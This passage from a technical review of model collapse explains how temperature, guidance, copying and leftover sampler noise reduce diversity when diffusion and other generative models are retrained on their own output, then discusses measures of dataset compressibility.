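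Sharpening and finite sampling also reinforce each other. If barred 7s start at 2% and plain ones at 98%, sharpening with β = 1.1 reduces the barred share to 0.19% after five rounds and 0.004% after ten. A batch of 5,000 sampled 7s would then contain an average of 0.2 barred ones, and most batches would have none.

For language models, the usual control is temperature. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, define temperature T as raising each probability to the power 1/T, so β = 1.1 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.91. Programs usually apply temperature to one token at a time, which is not quite the same as sharpening the distribution of whole texts. Two other common settings cut off the tail entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add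 up to p. Xie and Hu warn that low temperatures and very small values of k or p remove rare options from the generated data.

Keeping old data affects chance errors and sharpening differently. As the pool of training data grows, each new batch changes the estimates less than the one before, so the total chance error can stay finite. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that refitting a bell curve to such a pool can avoid collapse even if the share of real data falls towards zero.

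Marchi and colleagues also study a pool that grows as the loop adds each newly generated example. They find that at a temperature of exactly 1, the probabilities drift only a limited amount, provided that training errors average out. At any lower temperature, an accurate learner ends up producing a single output, whatever its starting point in almost all cases. At any higher temperature, some outputs may vanish while the rest become equally likely.

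Their theorems describe the limit, which may take very many rounds to reach. By their equation, the two templates would go from 60:40 to 74:26 only after the pool had grown more than 10,000-fold. Under full replacement, the same change takes ten rounds.

### Guidance and the network's own bias

In diffusion models, guidance has an effect similar to a low temperature. At each denoising step, the network estimates a score, the direction in which the image would become more probable. In classifier-free guidance, it estimates the score once with the label and once without it, and the program combines them:

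total score = unconditional score + w × (conditional score − unconditional score).

A guidance scale w of 1 gives ordinary sampling with the label, and a larger w exaggerates the label's effect. It roughly multiplies the probability of each image within its class by p(label | image)^(w − 1), which favours images that clearly belong to the class. The formula is approximate because the program applies guidance at every noise level, not just to finished images.

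Suppose half of all 7s have a shape that a classifier identifies as a 7 with 99% confidence, and the other half look somewhat like a 1 and are identified as a 7 with 70% confidence. Guidance with w = 2 would change the proportions from 50:50 to about 59:41. If the classifier's confidence stayed the same, ten rounds would bring them to 97:3. Guidance can therefore also eliminate a common form because it is ambiguous.

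Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, tested guidance in a loop of six rounds. In each round they fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the images from the previous round, always with the same text prompts. The four image sets showed Pokémon characters, handwriting, butterflies and celebrity faces. Quality began to fall in the third round, and the images became unrecognisable two or three rounds later. Recall also fell in every experiment.

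The guidance scale had a larger effect on how fast the images degraded than any of the eleven other factors tested, including the learning rate, the prompts and the size of the dataset. At a scale of 7.5, a common choice, colours became saturated and patterns began to repeat. At 1.0, which adds no extra guidance, the images grew blurry and lost their structure. Intermediate scales gave the best results, at about 2.5 for the Pokémon and handwriting and 1.5 for the photographs.

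Yoon and colleagues suggest that guidance acts like selective breeding. If each round discards images with too little fine detail, the average amount of detail rises steadily while its variance levels off. Strong guidance can therefore push images beyond what is typical of the original data, as the saturated colours show. In their model, weak guidance selects in the opposite direction, so the average amount of detail falls and the images blur. The model also explains why the best guidance scale lies between these extremes and above 1, which a rule that only concentrates probability on common images would not predict.

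Networks can also sharpen a distribution without any guidance. Gilestro trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST digits in three stroke thicknesses, making thirty kinds of digit, and then trained a fresh copy each round on the previous copy's output. Within fifteen rounds, only one blurred kind remained. This was faster than drift predicts, and Gilestro could reproduce the difference by adding a temperature to the drift model. Two sequence-generating networks had the opposite bias. They gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so missing items could come back and variety fell more slowly than drift predicts.

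Diffusion models show some evidence of the same bias. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) analyses a simplified diffusion model mathematically and tests it on data with the statistics of MNIST digits. The model loses variance within each mode when first trained and loses more when retrained. Even a modest bias would outweigh drift. A model that lost 10% of its variance per round would lose half of it in seven rounds, regardless of sample size.

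### From new images to copies

Shi and colleagues describe another route to repetition, in which a diffusion model stops producing new images and starts reproducing its training set. In their main experiments, they ran a full-replacement loop starting from each of six nested subsets of CIFAR-10, which ranged from 1,024 to 32,768 photographs. With the largest subset, the first models produced images quite unlike their nearest training images, but after several rounds the models could only copy the images they were trained on.

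Earlier research had found that diffusion models copy small datasets and generalise from large ones, but this shift occurred while the number of training images stayed the same. Shi and colleagues propose that a large generated dataset can still contain little information. As the images gather into tight clusters, the entropy of the dataset falls and the next model has less variety to learn from.

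The 0.91 correlation between this entropy and the novelty of the model's output may partly result from how they are measured, since both measures depend on distances between neighbouring images. But results from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and from training loops that kept old data fell along the same line as those from CIFAR-10 under full replacement.

Random copying alone can reduce variety quickly. If a model only copies training images at random, each image is its own rare category, with one expected copy in the next sample. About 63% of the distinct images survive the first round, 27% survive five rounds and 16% survive ten. Out of 5,000 different images of the digit 7, about 100 would remain after 100 rounds.

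Those 100 images would be a random selection, so they would vary nearly as much as the original 5,000, but almost every image would have exact duplicates. This resembles the fairly stable variance and tight clusters that Shi and colleagues observed. The calculation doesn't explain why images cluster while a model is still producing new ones. Shi and colleagues leave this open, but name finite samples, training errors and model bias as possible causes.

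They also tried to slow the process by choosing more varied training sets. Their Greedy Selection method starts with one random image and repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest chosen image is farthest away. If five candidates lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 9, and the first choice is 0, the method adds 9 and then 5, rather than the near-duplicates at 0.1 and 0.2. Because this method can favour extremes too strongly, they also tested a milder version, the Threshold Decay Filter, which accepts any image far enough from those already chosen and lowers the required distance until the set is full.

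They tested both methods on 32,768 CIFAR-10 images, 8,192 faces from FFHQ and 12,000 MNIST digits. Under full replacement, each model generated twice the number of images used to train the next, and the selection method discarded half. When old data was kept, the method chose a fixed number from all the real and synthetic images so far. Greedy Selection made the output more novel on all three datasets in both regimes. In one loop that kept old data, FID after eight rounds was 44.7 with Greedy Selection and 75.7 with random selection.

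Some of that improvement probably came from real data. On the faces, Greedy Selection filled 65% of the eighth training set with real images, compared with 12.5% under random selection, because real images lay outside the tight synthetic clusters. The full-replacement results are better evidence for the value of variety, since no real images were available to choose. On CIFAR-10, training on the selected half of the generated images gave a better FID than training on all of them. FID also varied with the share kept, from 38.2 at 80% to 49.5 with all the generated images and 56.0 at only 20%.

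Shi and colleagues also ran a single round with a more realistic mixture of the original 32,768 photographs, 10,000 new real ones and 10,000 synthetic ones. The first model, trained only on the original photographs, had an FID of 28.0. Training on 40,000 images chosen at random from the mixture gave a worse FID of 30.8, while training on 40,000 selected ones gave 27.5. With selection, the model was slightly better than the first, but one round can't show whether the improvement would last.

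### Templates, chance winners and the effect of labels

Digits that all look like the most common or clearest version of their class suggest sharpening, either by the sampling method or by the network. Under drift and random copying, chance determines which examples survive, so an odd-looking 7 can be among them. Running the same loop several times with different seeds could help distinguish these causes. If the same templates came back every time, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Comparing outputs with the previous round's images can also reveal copying, because each copy closely matches a particular image, while a template produced by sharpening need not match any.

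Class labels fix the number of images per digit, which stops any digit from disappearing by chance. Over 100 rounds this protection matters little, because even without labels a digit that starts at 10% of 50,000 samples would typically drift by only 1.3 percentage points. Labels do not prevent drift within each digit.

The quota matters more when sampling is sharpened. Without it, two digits that start at 11% and 9% would reach a ratio of almost four to one after 20 rounds with β = 1.1. Sharpening a continuous distribution also favours classes whose images closely resemble one another, because their probability is more concentrated. A quota stops both effects from changing the balance between classes, but each class can still shrink towards its own template. Similarly, a quota keeps copied images of every digit in the dataset, but copies can still multiply within a digit.

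Labels also make classifier-free guidance possible, and guidance can speed up the loss of diversity within each class. Shi and colleagues used guidance on MNIST in a loop that kept old data. The digits were clearer than those from an unguided model without labels, but the samples within each class soon became nearly identical. FID still improved, from 74.4 to 66.2 in the eighth round. Adding their selection method restored much of the variety and lowered FID to 22.4.

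## What repeated generation converges to in diffusion models

Drift, sharpening and copying describe how variety shrinks from one round to the next. Two teams have also tried to work out where a loop of diffusion models ends up in the long run. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) derives the end state from a small amount of noise that samplers leave in every image. Vats and colleagues treat the loop as a random process that eventually stops depending on its starting point and keeps only a few directions of variation, an outcome they call neural resonance. The two theories differ most for a loop with no real data, where Khelifa and colleagues predict pure noise.

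### Why samplers leave some noise behind

In the process that Khelifa and colleagues analyse, an image X₀ turns gradually into static. After a noising time t it has become

Xₜ = e^(−t/2) · X₀ + √(1 − e^(−t)) · Z,

where Z is random noise with variance 1 in every pixel. At t = 0 the image is clean, and at large t almost nothing of it remains. Sampling runs this process backwards, using the score that the network has learned for each noise level.

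The score is hard to learn near t = 0 because it can grow without limit as t approaches zero. Suppose the data consisted of a single image. At a small t, each pixel of a noisy copy would be about √t away from its clean value, and the score would point back toward that value with a magnitude of about 1/√t per pixel, or about 32 at t = 0.001. The score grows in the same way around each image in a finite dataset, or around a thin surface on which the data lie. Developers therefore stop the sampler at a small positive time t₀.

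An image from such a sampler still contains a little noise, and would even if the network had learned every score perfectly from unlimited data. This noise hardly matters in a single round. With t₀ = 0.001, the output keeps 99.95% of the original contrast, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. But the next model is trained on those slightly noisy images and adds more noise. Two rounds of noising for time t₀ have the same effect as one round for 2t₀, so the noise builds up.

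Unlike the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues listed, this one does not require a finite sample or a weak or badly trained network.

### The limiting distribution

Khelifa and colleagues assume that every training set contains a share α of fresh real data, with samples from the latest model making up the rest. (This α corresponds to γ in the general mixing formula given earlier, not to the α there.) In the limit, 10% of the model's output comes from real data added in the current round if α = 0.1. It has gone through the sampler once. Another 9% comes from real data added one round earlier and has gone through twice, 8.1% has gone through three times, and so on. If Uₜ(p) stands for a distribution p after noising for time t, the limit is

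p∞ = α · Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ · U₍ₖ₊₁₎ₜ₀(p_data), with k running from 0 upwards.

Repeated generation converges to a weighted mixture of progressively smoother copies of the real data. The average number of passes through the sampler is 1/α, which is ten when α = 0.1.

Khelifa and colleagues prove that the loop approaches this limit from any starting distribution with finite variance. They measure the remaining gap with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each round multiplies this distance by at most

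κ = √(1 − α) · e^(−t₀/2).

With α = t₀ = 0.1, κ is 0.90, so at most 36% of the gap remains after ten rounds.

Real training adds errors on top of the leftover noise. If each round's error is smaller than δ, the loop ends up within δ/(1 − κ) of the ideal limit. At t₀ = 0.001, this bound is about 19δ with 10% fresh data and 1.5δ with 90%. *Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds for the separate problem of how large such errors become over many rounds.

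More fresh data moves the limit towards a copy of the real data that has gone through the sampler once. It can't bring the limit any closer to the real data than that, because even a model trained only on real data leaves some noise. Reducing t₀ towards zero moves the limit to the real data itself, for any fixed positive α.

### Two peaks that merge

One of their examples has data with two peaks, such as a feature that separates plain 7s from barred ones. Half the data follow a bell curve centred at −a and half follow one centred at +a, each with standard deviation s, where a is larger than s. Noising pulls the centres towards zero and the variances towards 1. The peaks merge once the variance exceeds the squared distance of each centre from zero, so a copy of the data still has two peaks after k + 1 rounds only if

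(k + 1) · t₀ < ln(1 + a² − s²).

With a = 2 and s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.56. If t₀ = 0.1, copies that have gone through the sampler up to 15 times keep both peaks, while older copies have only one. With α = 0.1, the older copies make up 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of the limit. The whole mixture still has two peaks, but the density between them, which was almost zero in the real data, is now more than half their height. The model would often produce something between a plain and a barred 7.

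When one peak is much smaller than the other, the share of samples on its side can be misleading. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied loops in which they added noise to some of the synthetic examples between rounds. They showed that this noise can push common examples into a rare region while scattering the region's typical examples.

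For instance, suppose 95% of the data lie around −2 and 5% around +2, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the share of data above zero from 5% to 8.3%, but lowers the share within 0.5 of +2 from 3.4% to 1.8%. Someone who counted only the samples above zero would conclude that the rare group had become more common.

### Which features survive

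To find out what the smoothing removes, Khelifa and colleagues describe a distribution by its averages of Hermite polynomials, a standard family ordered by degree. Degree 1 captures the mean, and degree 2 adds variances and correlations. Higher degrees capture increasingly fine departures from a bell curve, such as skewed tails and multiple peaks.

The fate of each feature follows from a short calculation. Noising for time t₀ multiplies a degree-n average by r = e^(−n·t₀/2). If its value in the real data is a and its value in the current model is x, the training mixture has the value αa + (1 − α)x, and the next model has r times that. The loop settles when x no longer changes:

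x = r · (αa + (1 − α)x).

Solving for x/a gives the share that survives,

α · e^(−n·t₀/2) / (1 − (1 − α) · e^(−n·t₀/2)),

which is the factor in their Proposition 3.4. The table shows some values:

| Degree n | α = 0.1, t₀ = 0.1 | α = 0.5, t₀ = 0.1 | α = 0.1, t₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.952 |

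With α = t₀ = 0.1, the limit keeps about two thirds of a degree-1 feature and an eighth of a degree-10 feature. The loss is far smaller at t₀ = 0.001, the value Khelifa and colleagues used for real images. The formula depends on the degree n and t₀ only through their product, so at t₀ = 0.001 a degree-100 feature loses about a third of its strength, the same as a degree-1 feature at t₀ = 0.1.

Khelifa and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones. Here "high" refers to the degree of the polynomial, not to fine detail in the picture. The images become grainy rather than blurry, because leftover static adds fine variation between neighbouring pixels.

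### The test on CIFAR-10

Khelifa and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that Shi and colleagues also used. They ran eight rounds with t₀ = 0.001 for each of five shares of fresh data between 10% and 90%, drawing 50,000 synthetic images per round. Since nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, they approximated the limit by adding the prescribed amounts of noise to samples from a model trained only on real images.

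With 10% fresh data, the FID between the model's output and the limiting distribution fell from about 33 after the first round to about 5 after the eighth. The other loops also ended near 5, and those with more fresh data reached that level sooner. Khelifa and colleagues attribute the remaining distance to training error and noise in measuring FID.

These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that leftover sampling noise drives the change. Fresh data dilutes what earlier rounds passed on, so it would make a loop settle faster whatever the source of error. Eight rounds is also a short run at α = 0.1, since in the ideal version of the loop, 43% of the eighth model's output would still descend from the starting data.

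For their second measurement, Khelifa and colleagues looked at how much power the images had at the highest spatial frequencies, which carry the finest visible detail. With 10% fresh data, about half of that power had disappeared after eight rounds, whereas with 90% the loss stayed below 15%. Leftover noise would have increased this power. They conclude that the trained sampler itself smooths the images and that this error accumulates over the loop. The most visible damage in their experiment therefore came from imperfect learning or sampling, which the ideal theory leaves out. The measurement can't test the prediction about high-degree features, because power at a given spatial frequency depends only on variances and correlations.

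If leftover noise did drive the loss, reducing t₀ from round to round would remedy it. Khelifa and colleagues prove that when t₀ shrinks to zero over the rounds and α stays fixed, the ideal loop returns to the real distribution. In a calculation with a two-dimensional mixture of bell curves over 50 rounds, a fixed t₀ of 0.5 left a permanent gap, while dividing t₀ by the round number, or by its square, kept reducing the gap. In practice, shrinking t₀ brings back the problem that led developers to stop early. The proof of stable scores requires data with a smooth density, and Khelifa and colleagues note that data on a low-dimensional surface may not have one. For such data they suggest keeping t₀ above a small positive floor, or reducing the share of fresh data along with t₀. The second option controls only the fresh part of the training mixture, so the synthetic part would need a further argument.

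### The loop as a Markov chain

Vats and colleagues start from the more general idea of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. In latent feedback, where a frozen model generates images from features of its own previous images, the state can be a single image. In retraining, the state is the distribution of a whole dataset. Full replacement is a Markov chain because each model is trained only on the previous model's samples.

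Neural resonance reportedly requires two conditions. The first is ergodicity, meaning that the chain approaches the same stationary distribution from any starting point. For example, if an image switches from template A to template B with a probability of 1% per round, and from B to A with a probability of 2%, in the long run it will show A two thirds of the time, even if it began as B. The drift model of the previous section is not ergodic, because a template that has taken over completely stays, and the starting proportions affect which template takes over.

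The other condition, directional contraction, means that the features of the images shrink towards fewer and fewer axes. Vats and colleagues use the term neural resonance for the low-dimensional structure that remains when both conditions hold.

A simple loop with ten features shows how this can work. In each round, the loop multiplies one feature by 0.99 and the other nine by 0.1, then adds independent noise of variance 1 to each. The variance of a feature with multiplier m settles at 1/(1 − m²), which is about 50 for the first feature and 1.01 for each of the others. The participation ratio, the effective number of directions that carry the variance, is only 1.4. Every starting point leads to this distribution, and most of the variance lies along the direction that the loop damps least.

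### Sound and zebras

The idea comes from Alvin Lucier's 1969 composition *I Am Sitting in a Room*. Lucier recorded some spoken sentences, played the tape in a room while recording it again, and repeated this until the words turned into tones. A room returns some frequencies more strongly than others, and these differences multiply with each round. If a frequency comes back each time at 90% of the strength of the loudest one, after 50 rounds its relative strength is 0.5% of what it was at the start.

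Vats and colleagues simulated repeated re-recording by filtering a reading of *War and Peace* 50 times through the measured acoustics of each of ten spaces, resetting the volume after every round. They also ran CycleGAN, a pair of networks that turn pictures of horses into zebras and back, for 200 rounds. In some cases the images settled into stripes or other textures, and the result depended on the starting picture. Over the whole run, the spread and both measures of dimension tended to rise, with large swings between rounds.

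They class both loops as non-ergodic because neither contains any randomness. The CycleGAN results support this classification, since different starting pictures led to different outcomes. But a lack of randomness does not by itself make a loop non-ergodic. For example, repeatedly halving a number involves no randomness, yet the result approaches zero from any starting number.

Under Vats and colleagues' definition, the audio loop that gave neural resonance its name doesn't exhibit it, even though the loop concentrates sound into a few resonant frequencies. They accept this, and say that the sound approaches end states fixed by the filter rather than a single distribution smoothed by noise.

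### From randomness to a unique limit

For the diffusion loops, the case for ergodicity rests on the noise in sampling. Vats and colleagues describe the comparison loops as lacking "one-step positive density", the property that a single round can produce any possible image, however improbable. The standard argument from this property to neural resonance has four steps:

1. From any current image, the next image has a positive probability density everywhere, because the sampler uses random noise.
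2. The distributions of the next image from any two starting images therefore overlap. If pixel values have fixed limits and the model responds continuously to its input, this overlap has a smallest value, ε.
3. Two copies of the loop can be coupled so that they coincide with a probability of at least ε in each round, and then stay together. The chance that they still differ after n rounds is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so both approach the same stationary distribution.
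4. If the features also contract towards a few axes, the stationary distribution has few effective dimensions.

The third step proves that the loop's output eventually stops depending on its starting point, but the guaranteed speed may be too slow to be useful. Suppose the next images from two starting points follow bell curves whose centres are 20 standard deviations apart. Their overlap is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so the guarantee would take effect only after some 10²³ rounds. Diffusion samplers add noise at many levels, so the real overlap may be far larger, and a loop can mix much faster than its worst case. Still, proving that ε is positive does not show that 50 or 250 rounds are enough.

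The first step is also in tension with the fourth. A distribution with positive density everywhere can't lie on a surface of lower dimension, because any such surface has zero volume and so zero probability. The "invariant manifold" can therefore only be a region that the images stay near. This is a reasonable reading, since Vats and colleagues describe the stationary distribution as noise-smoothed. For example, with variances of 1 and 0.0001 in two directions, the participation ratio is 1.0002, although the data still fill the plane. Under this reading, the number of directions that survive depends on how much variation one chooses to ignore.

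Contraction does not follow from ergodicity. If the ten-feature loop multiplied every feature by 0.5, it would be just as ergodic, but its participation ratio would be ten. Vats and colleagues infer contraction from measurements on the image loops, where the participation ratio fell even when the spread within classes grew. The measurements support their description of those loops, but don't explain why a diffusion model should damp some directions more than others or predict which directions will survive.

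### Does retraining forget where it started?

The coupling argument applies most directly to latent feedback, where one frozen model defines the same random step in every round. The model's parameters also permanently retain information from the real images, so the loop can still produce digits even when its output no longer depends on the first batch.

Retraining changes the model each time, but the loop still follows a single rule if the state is the whole dataset and each round trains a new model and samples from it. Ergodicity is then a much stronger claim, because the loop must end in the same distribution whether it began with digits or with any other images of the same size. Only the current dataset carries information about the original images.

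The labelled digits can test whether the loop's long-run distribution depends on its starting data. Suppose the labels 1 and 7 were exchanged in the original data and the same loop were run. The training procedure treats the two labels alike, so the results should be the same except with the labels exchanged. If every start led to the same long-run distribution, a model given the label 7 would eventually be as likely to draw a 1 as a 7. In the actual loop, each label still produced its own digit after 100 rounds, so the output still depended on the original data even though both drift curves had levelled off.

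The flat curves could therefore reflect a long-lasting state that is not the unique limit, or one of several possible end states. Vats and colleagues define "empirical stationarity" as a change in FID below a chosen tolerance. They acknowledge that CycleGAN also produces apparent plateaus, which they attribute to absorption into a particular end state. They class unconditional retraining as ergodic, although they report that it was still drifting after all 100 rounds.

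The fixed random seeds are another problem. If every round reused the same starting noise, sampling noise and random training choices, the retraining loop would contain no new randomness, so it would also be non-ergodic by the criterion that Vats and colleagues apply to CycleGAN. Running the loop from several starting datasets, with new seeds in every round, would test the claim much more directly than longer plateaus would.

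### Static or a few surviving directions

Without fresh data, the smoothing that Khelifa and colleagues describe continues until nothing of the real images remains. The outputs converge to pure static, in which every pixel varies independently and by the same amount. In this ideal loop, the final distribution doesn't depend on the starting point, as expected of an ergodic chain, but the outputs spread out in all available directions. For images of 784 pixels, the participation ratio in pixel space would rise to 784. Vats and colleagues instead predict a low ratio, with a few features still varying after the rest have faded.

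Their own loops look more like the second prediction, since neither the digits nor the photographs turned into noise. Leftover noise would also build up far too slowly to explain the photographs. At t₀ = 0.001, if the pixels started with a variance of 1, noise would make up only 0.5% of the variance after five rounds and 10% after 100. It would take nearly 700 rounds to reach half.

A small change in the sampler can bring the two accounts closer together. Many samplers finish by replacing the slightly noisy image with the network's best estimate of the clean one. Khelifa and colleagues mention such corrections but analyse a sampler that simply stops. The best estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and averages vary less than the images themselves. For a feature that follows a bell curve with variance v, an exact estimate of this kind changes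 the variance to

v² / (v + c), where c = e^(t₀) − 1.

With t₀ = 0.001, each round removes roughly 0.001 from the variance of every direction, as long as the variance is well above that amount. A direction that starts with a variance of 1 keeps 99% of it after ten rounds, but one that starts at 0.01 keeps only 16%. The narrow directions disappear first and the wide ones last for hundreds of rounds, without noise building up. Even with perfect learning, the loop therefore passes through a long phase with few effective directions. If fine detail occupies the narrow directions, as it often does in photographs, the images would lose detail at high spatial frequencies. This might explain part of the smoothing measured on CIFAR-10, although training errors could also produce it.

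Other experiments suggest that "a few surviving directions" is an incomplete description. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* that the low-dimensional structure in features of synthetic images degraded over the rounds. This need not contradict Vats and colleagues, because a simpler structure could replace that of the original data as it breaks down. A low dimension late in the loop therefore doesn't show that the loop has preserved the structure of the real data. The tight clusters that Shi and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 loops could also be spread across many directions, so the participation ratio could remain high even with few distinct images left.

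## What it means for a dataset to be compressible

If repeatedly training a model on its own output ends with many copies of a few images, the resulting dataset takes little space to store, because a file needs only the distinct images and a count of each. The dataset can still have a high participation ratio, so it can be highly compressible by file size but not by participation ratio. Whether compressible data speeds up the loss of diversity therefore depends on which measure of compressibility is used.

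### Code length and entropy

Lossless compression shortens a file in such a way that a program can restore it exactly. As Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, any model that assigns probabilities can do this. An item with probability p gets a code of about −log₂ p bits, so common items have short codes and rare ones have long codes. Suppose handwritten 7s come in four forms:

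| Form | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Barred | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Curved | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| With a flourish | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average is 1.75 bits per drawing, compared with 2 bits for a code that treats all four forms alike. This average is the entropy of the distribution, and no lossless code can average fewer bits in the long run. A bad model makes the file longer. If the model had the probabilities in reverse order, with 1/8 for plain 7s and 1/2 for those with a flourish, the average would rise to 2.6 bits. The excess over the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

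The same method works on images, one pixel at a time. A background pixel takes 0.014 bits to encode if the model assigned its value a probability of 99%, and 6.6 bits if it assigned 1%. A better generative model is therefore also a better compressor, and a measured code length depends on both the model and the data.

### Shortest programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Unlike entropy, it applies to a single file and needs no probabilities. An ordinary compressor processes the first million digits of π as if they were random, but a short program can print them. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on it.

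A compressor's output can be far longer than the shortest program that generates the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the random-number generators used in cryptography, which turn a short seed into a long sequence. The sequence has a short program, but it is thought that no efficient compressor can find it. A neural network trained on such data would face the same difficulty, so for training, the length a practical compressor can achieve matters more than the length of the shortest program.

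### Tolerated error and dimension

Rate–distortion theory asks how many bits an image needs if the restored version may differ from the original by a certain amount. For a feature that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and a tolerated mean squared error D below σ², the answer is

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D).

If D is 1, a feature with variance 100 takes 3.3 bits to encode. A feature with variance 1 or less takes no bits, because replacing it with its average is accurate enough.

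Intrinsic dimension describes how fast the number of bits needed to locate a point grows as the tolerance shrinks. Halving the tolerated distance adds about one bit for every independent direction. But a set with fewer dimensions can be less compressible when the tolerance is large. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line 1,024 units long, locating one to within one unit takes 10 bits, while in a cube with sides 2 units long it takes only 3. To within a sixteenth of a unit, it takes 14 bits on the line and 15 in the cube.

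### One image or a whole collection

A picture of random static barely compresses, but a thousand copies of it compress to almost the size of one. The saving comes from what the images share. In an example from Hurwitz and colleagues, the strings "ababa" and "babab" take 4 bytes each when compressed separately but only 5 bytes when compressed together. "ababa" and a string that has little in common with it take 9 bytes in total when compressed separately and 8 when compressed together.

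With a learned compressor, the shared information is in the network, which anyone restoring the images also needs. The minimum description length principle therefore adds the two costs:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, compressed the 10,000 MNIST test digits with a variational autoencoder. The compressed digits took 1.41 bits per pixel, or about 11 million bits in total, not counting the network. Its layer sizes imply about half a million parameters, which would take another 16 million bits at 32 bits each. The general-purpose program bz2 needed 1.42 bits per pixel with no trained network. The network saves only 0.01 bits per pixel by comparison, so it would take about two million digits to offset the bits needed to store its parameters,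 or fewer if the parameters were compressed too.

### Variety between and within classes

For data with class labels, the code length splits into two parts:

bits per image = bits for the class + bits for the image, given its class.

When the ten digits are equally common, encoding the class of an MNIST image takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 740 to 1,100 bits needed for the whole image, so the code length of the whole set is a very poor measure of the balance between classes.

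Two sets with equal code lengths can also differ in whether their variety is between classes or within them. Suppose one set has 1,024 equally common classes with one template each, and the other has a single class with 1,024 equally common templates. Once the decoder has the templates, each image takes 10 bits to encode in either set. In label-guided retraining, a quota for each class would protect every template in the first set but would not prevent the loss of templates in the second.

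### Published estimates

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of standard image sets by applying Levina and Bickel's nearest-neighbour method to their pixels. Recent papers report code lengths below the 8 bits that each uncompressed value takes. *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) reports 0.94 bits per pixel for MNIST, and *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports 2.43 bits per colour value for CIFAR-10. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, obtained 2.50 for CIFAR-10 and 2.59 for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the resolution of ImageNet-5.

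| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension, k = 3 to 20 | Bits per value | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7–13 | 0.94–1.41 | 740–1,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13–26 | 2.43–2.50 | 7,500–7,700 |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | 2.59 | 127,000 |

Compressed ImageNet takes two to three times as many bits per value as MNIST. It takes more than a hundred times as many bits per image, mainly because each photograph has 63 times as many values. Resolution also affects the number of bits per value. Shen and colleagues report 3.01 bits per value for ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 2.50 for CIFAR-10 at the same size.

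How much more compressible one dataset is than another depends on the compressor. Townsend and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels needed about twice as many bits per value as MNIST digits with PNG, and almost five times as many with bz2. But the digits needed fewer bits with every compressor they compared.

In the table, only the 1.41 for MNIST comes from actual compressed files. The other figures come from the probabilities that models assign, but compressed files can reach similar rates. *WaveLLM* (2026), a lossless compressor based on a language model, needs 2.24 to 2.51 bits per value on three collections of photographs.

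Some published likelihoods are not code lengths. Maat and Bloem (2026) point out in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* that a probability for a whole-number pixel value translates into bits, but a probability density does not. For example, a uniform density of 8 over an interval of width 1/8 would give a "length" of −3 bits, and measuring in units an eighth as large would change it to 0. Shen and colleagues explain that researchers usually avoid this problem by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value, which makes the result an upper limit on the code length.

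Dimension estimates vary even more. Pope and colleagues also tried three other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One gave 25 for MNIST and 96 for CIFAR-10, another gave 7 for both, and a third gave MNIST the higher dimension, at 15 against 11. They preferred the nearest-neighbour method because it did better on artificial images whose true dimension they could limit. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a diffusion model and obtained 97 for MNIST at full size, but only 30 after shrinking the digits to 12 by 12 pixels. The estimate of 97 is higher than any that Pope and colleagues found for ImageNet, so only estimates made with the same method are comparable.

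The nearest-neighbour method tends to underestimate high dimensions, which also affects these figures. Pope and colleagues added noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which made the true dimension at least 256, but the estimates were 20 to 28. ImageNet's true dimension could therefore be well above 43.

Part of the gap in estimated intrinsic dimension between MNIST and ImageNet comes from how the images were prepared. When Pope and colleagues resized both to 32 by 32 pixels and took two classes at a time, the lowest estimates were 7.5 for MNIST and 15.4 for ImageNet, a ratio of about two instead of almost four.

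### Noise, templates and captions

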